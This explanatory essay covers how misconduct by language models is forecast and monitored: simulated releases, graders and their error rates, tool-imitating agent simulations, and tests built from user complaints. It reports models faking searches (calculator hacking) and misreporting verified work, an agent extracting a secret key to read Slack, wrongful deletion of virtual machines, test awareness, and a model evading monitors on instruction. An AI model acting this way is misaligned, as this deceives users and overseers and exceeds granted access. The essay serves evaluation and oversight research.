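Simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If p is the forecast rate and graders flag K of N real replies, the score is

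−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. This score gives most weight to common misbehaviour. Underestimating fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 therefore cost more than underestimating calculator hacking by a factor of 21. If the forecast for fabricated facts had merely matched the no-change forecast, simulation would have come out ahead on average.

Simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change, so it needs to know how often a predicted change comes true. In 8 categories, the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in 5 of them and in the opposite direction in 3.

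One remedy is to compare two simulations, so that faults affecting both cancel out. Simulated harassment rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. The real rates were much higher (56.0 and 63.4), but the simulations correctly indicated little change between the models. OpenAI used this comparison in its system card for GPT-5.6.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic in its browser tool and passes it off as a search, first appeared in GPT-5.1, in November 2025. It had the highest rate of any misconduct that OpenAI tracked in the GPT-5 series.

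Suppose the kettle customer asks how many days have passed since the 3rd. The assistant calculates the answer in the browser tool but tells her it looked it up. The number is right, so she has no reason to correct it, ask again or complain. A grader that can read the tool call can see that the assistant did a calculation instead of the search it claimed.

Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have exposed the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew what had gone wrong.

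The simulation predicted the behaviour's frequency badly. The behaviour occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that this would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled, to 35.2. Relying on the prediction, OpenAI would have thought the problem nearly solved. Chance can't explain the gap, because 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate and only three or four at the predicted one.

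To find the source of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again. If the new replies showed misbehaviour less often than the original ones, the simulated environment was the cause, since the model and the conversations were the same. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the environment and less from changes in what people asked. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service. OpenAI has since corrected this mismatch.

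In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that series. An earlier version of the simulation missed about 95% of cases, so a zero from it would have meant little. OpenAI has changed the simulation considerably since then. When it replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error for misconduct was 1.5, though several errors were too large to be chance. The changes also prevented OpenAI from fairly checking its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use. That check is the last step of the method, and it exposed the earlier calculator-hacking error.

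### How rare a new misbehaviour the audit can find

Before they examined GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new misbehaviour would have to be for the audit to find it. They assumed that the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. To keep the total chance of missing any of them at 5%, each can have only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The detection threshold is the smallest rate θ for which

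Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.005.

With N at about 700,000 replies, θ is 0.00286%, or roughly one reply in 35,000. A misbehaviour at that rate would occur 20 times on average among those replies. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic, as the team had predicted.

The weak point is the assumption that ten occurrences are enough for the audit to notice, since the only evidence for it is calculator hacking. At a rate of one in 100,000, the false warranty confirmation would occur about seven times in a sample of this size, which is too few for the guarantee to cover.

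### What graders get wrong

Checking a forecast after release shows whether graders flag simulated and real replies equally often, but not whether the flags are right. A grader that makes the same mistake on both kinds of reply will make the forecast look accurate.

At these rates, a grader needs very high specificity. GPT-5.4's replies drew 3.7 flags per 100,000 for unsafe help with self-harm. A grader with 99.99% specificity would have raised about ten false flags per 100,000, so the real grader's specificity must be higher. But even at 99.998%, about two of the 3.7 flags would be false. A steady error rate still allows comparisons between models, as it does when a developer tracks repeated requests, but the figures themselves may be far from the true rates.

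Graders that look for deception also depend on the model's chain of thought. A fact counts as fabricated here if the model presents it as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise, so a grader can't identify one from the reply alone. OpenAI says its grader for this category has lower precision. The reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

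### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because one session can involve hundreds of tool calls. An unreleased model connected to live systems could also cause the damage the simulation is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another model to imitate the tools. That model has access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only connections to other services.

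Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitation tools had none of this information, and 49.5% when they had all of it. Random guessing would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra used this approach. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, fewer than half of the 73 that GPT-5.6 Sol received on the same coding tasks. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A user who cared only about the notifications might have reacted positively.

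The drop may overstate the improvement. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Among tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Astra's reasoning may also reveal less, which could account for some of the difference.

OpenAI has some evidence that simulations of agents correctly predict whether misconduct will rise or fall. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more serious misconduct than from GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size. The monitoring also caught cases where users reacted. Sol had permission to delete three virtual machines, could not find them, deleted three others instead, and stopped after the user objected. In another case, it wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation,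 and did not admit this was false until challenged.

With the release of Astra in September 2026, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to all the model's tool use outside the company, which takes significant computing power. Because the monitor covers all of this traffic rather than a sample, it could catch failures too rare to appear in a simulation. It also doesn't depend on anyone objecting.

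### Using public conversations

Outsiders can replay conversations from WildChat instead of OpenAI's private logs. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each. The average error against ChatGPT's real misbehaviour rates was 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

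Outside auditors usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for misconduct from 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance. An auditor could therefore use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but would often be wrong about which of two models is safer. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so they contain little of the work people now do with agents.

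### Production rates and tests made from complaints

System cards have begun to report how often models fail in ordinary use as well as on difficult tests. The GPT-5 chart that showed major factual errors in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses also shows them in 11.6% of responses from gpt-5-main, the faster model released with it, and 20.6% from the older GPT-4o. The chart includes the number of correct claims per response because a model can make fewer mistakes by claiming less. OpenAI counted an average of 7.2 correct claims per response from gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 from o3, so saying less explains very little of the improvement. About 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, or roughly one incorrect claim for every three responses. Most of these errors were presumably minor, and users may have had little reason to react to them.

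In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast that Sol would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misreport finished work about 30% less often. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not adjust for multiple comparisons, so with 20 categories, about two would pass by chance even if nothing had changed.

OpenAI also builds tests from user complaints. Its system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra all have a section on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The new model answers again, and OpenAI measures how often it makes any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one.

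In the kettle case, the customer's complaint identifies "14 days" as the mistake, so a grader only has to look for that claim to see whether a new model repeats it. Finding any other error in the reply is much harder, because the grader has to check every statement without help. Users are good at picking out replies that failed, but they can't test a new model on thousands of such cases before release, so the grader does that.

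By these measures, GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated far fewer of the flagged ones. Astra improved on Sol in both respects. OpenAI points out that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the cases are unusually error-prone.

The comparison can also favour newer models. Suppose an older and a newer model each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. In a test built from the older model's mistakes, the older model fails every time and the newer one about 10% of the time. The comparison between Astra and Sol is therefore fair only if the flagged conversations came from models that resemble both equally. The test also leaves out errors that users never noticed or reported.

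### Corrections that graders fail to recognise

The strongest evidence against relying on graders alone comes from a 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. They had two models revise answers from 1,000 real cases, with and without the user's feedback. They used only the 47.9% of feedback that a model had judged useful to anyone asking the same question. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. It also chose the better revision from each pair, this time without access to the feedback.

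| Results on real conversations | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Problem fixed with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with feedback | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without feedback | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge preferred the fixed revision when only feedback had produced a fix | 34% | 54% |

The last row is the most worrying for developers who use graders. When the larger model needed feedback to fix a problem, the judge picked the better answer only about a third of the time.

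Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that models struggle to judge what they can't fix themselves. They tested this by giving the larger model pairs of revisions written by the smaller model, where only one revision in each pair had removed a planted error. The larger model picked the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could also fix the error unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. It also seemed to favour the polished style of revisions made without feedback.

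Telling the smaller model only that its answer was wrong raised the share of planted errors it fixed by about 10 percentage points. Telling it what the problem was raised that share by about 17 points, and telling it how to fix the problem raised it by about 32. A user's "That's wrong" can therefore contain information that a model reading the same conversation does not have.

The figures from real conversations may be unreliable. The judge decided whether a revision had fixed the problem by checking it against the user's feedback, which favours revisions written with that feedback in view. If the user was mistaken, following the feedback made the answer worse. The judge's decisions also agreed poorly with human labels on real data (a kappa of 0.24 on 63 examples), although they agreed well on planted errors (0.81). The 34% depends on the same decisions, and in some of those cases the judge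 may have been right to prefer the other answer. Human annotators could not settle the question because they found the long answers too difficult to compare.

The judge preferred the fixed revision in 54.6% of the cases where the larger model had needed feedback, and in 80.9% of such cases for the smaller model. It did better on the planted errors, which provide firmer evidence, choosing the original answer over a copy containing one planted error at least 96.6% of the time. Graders can evidently recognise many errors when a correct version is beside the wrong one and little else differs, but a monitor reading ordinary traffic has only one version.

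These results also concern general comparisons of quality, whereas OpenAI's misconduct graders check for specific behaviours and can read reasoning and tool calls. A grader may miss a subtle mistake in a medical answer but still detect that the model never ran the search it described.

### Who can know that a reply was wrong

Neither method can detect a failure without information that reveals it, and users and graders have different information.

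| Who can tell | Typical failures | More useful method |
|---|---|---|
| The user only | Misreading what the user wanted, or getting the user's own circumstances wrong | Corrections, repeated requests and reports |
| The grader only | Lying about a search or a test, or helping the user harm someone else | Grading with access to tool logs and reasoning |
| Both | Breaking an explicit instruction, contradicting itself, or writing code that fails during the session | Either, with graders covering users who stay silent |
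| Neither | Repeating a false belief that everyone shares, or trusting a tool that wrongly reports success | Outside records, complaints from other people and experiments |

Usage traces are most useful for detecting failures that only the user can recognise. If a customer wants a refund for a kettle and the assistant explains how to repair it, a grader may find the explanation accurate and clear. If the assistant recommends a plug that doesn't fit the customer's socket, the grader can't detect the mistake from the earlier conversation. The customer discovers it when the parcel arrives.

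Grading has the clearest advantage when the user can't see what happened or doesn't mind it. Examples are calculator hacking and the landlord's false reference for his tenant, where the grader can tell the accusation is untrue because the landlord said so in the conversation. The advantage is less certain for flattery. A grader with explicit instructions can look for it, as the classifiers in *Who's in Charge?* did, but a model that tends to agree with users may be too lenient with replies that do the same.

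When graders and users can both recognise bad replies, grading should find more of them, because many users who notice a problem say nothing. Users' reactions are still useful for checking the graders. If users repeatedly correct replies that the grader has passed, either the grader is missing something or the users share a misconception, and reading a few dozen conversations would usually show which.

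Simulation can reveal a fault before any customer meets it, whereas a trace exists only after someone has received the bad reply. But simulation covers only the system that the developer simulates. Anthropic's three faults of 2025 arose in the servers while the models were already in use, so a test before release could not have found them. Grading live replies might have caught them, particularly the Thai characters in English answers. The check on GPT-5.4 covered replies from the second and third weeks after its release, which is soon enough to test a forecast but too late for a fault that needs fixing the same day.

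Developers can sometimes give a grader the information it lacks. A grader given only the conversation can't check whether the shop allows returns for 14 days or 30, so only a customer who knows the rule could report the error. If the grader also had the current returns policy, it could flag the first wrong answer. The warranty case is harder if the registration system reports success by mistake, because the tool log then supports the assistant's false confirmation. The shop would have to compare the assistant's confirmations with the manufacturer's list of registered kettles.
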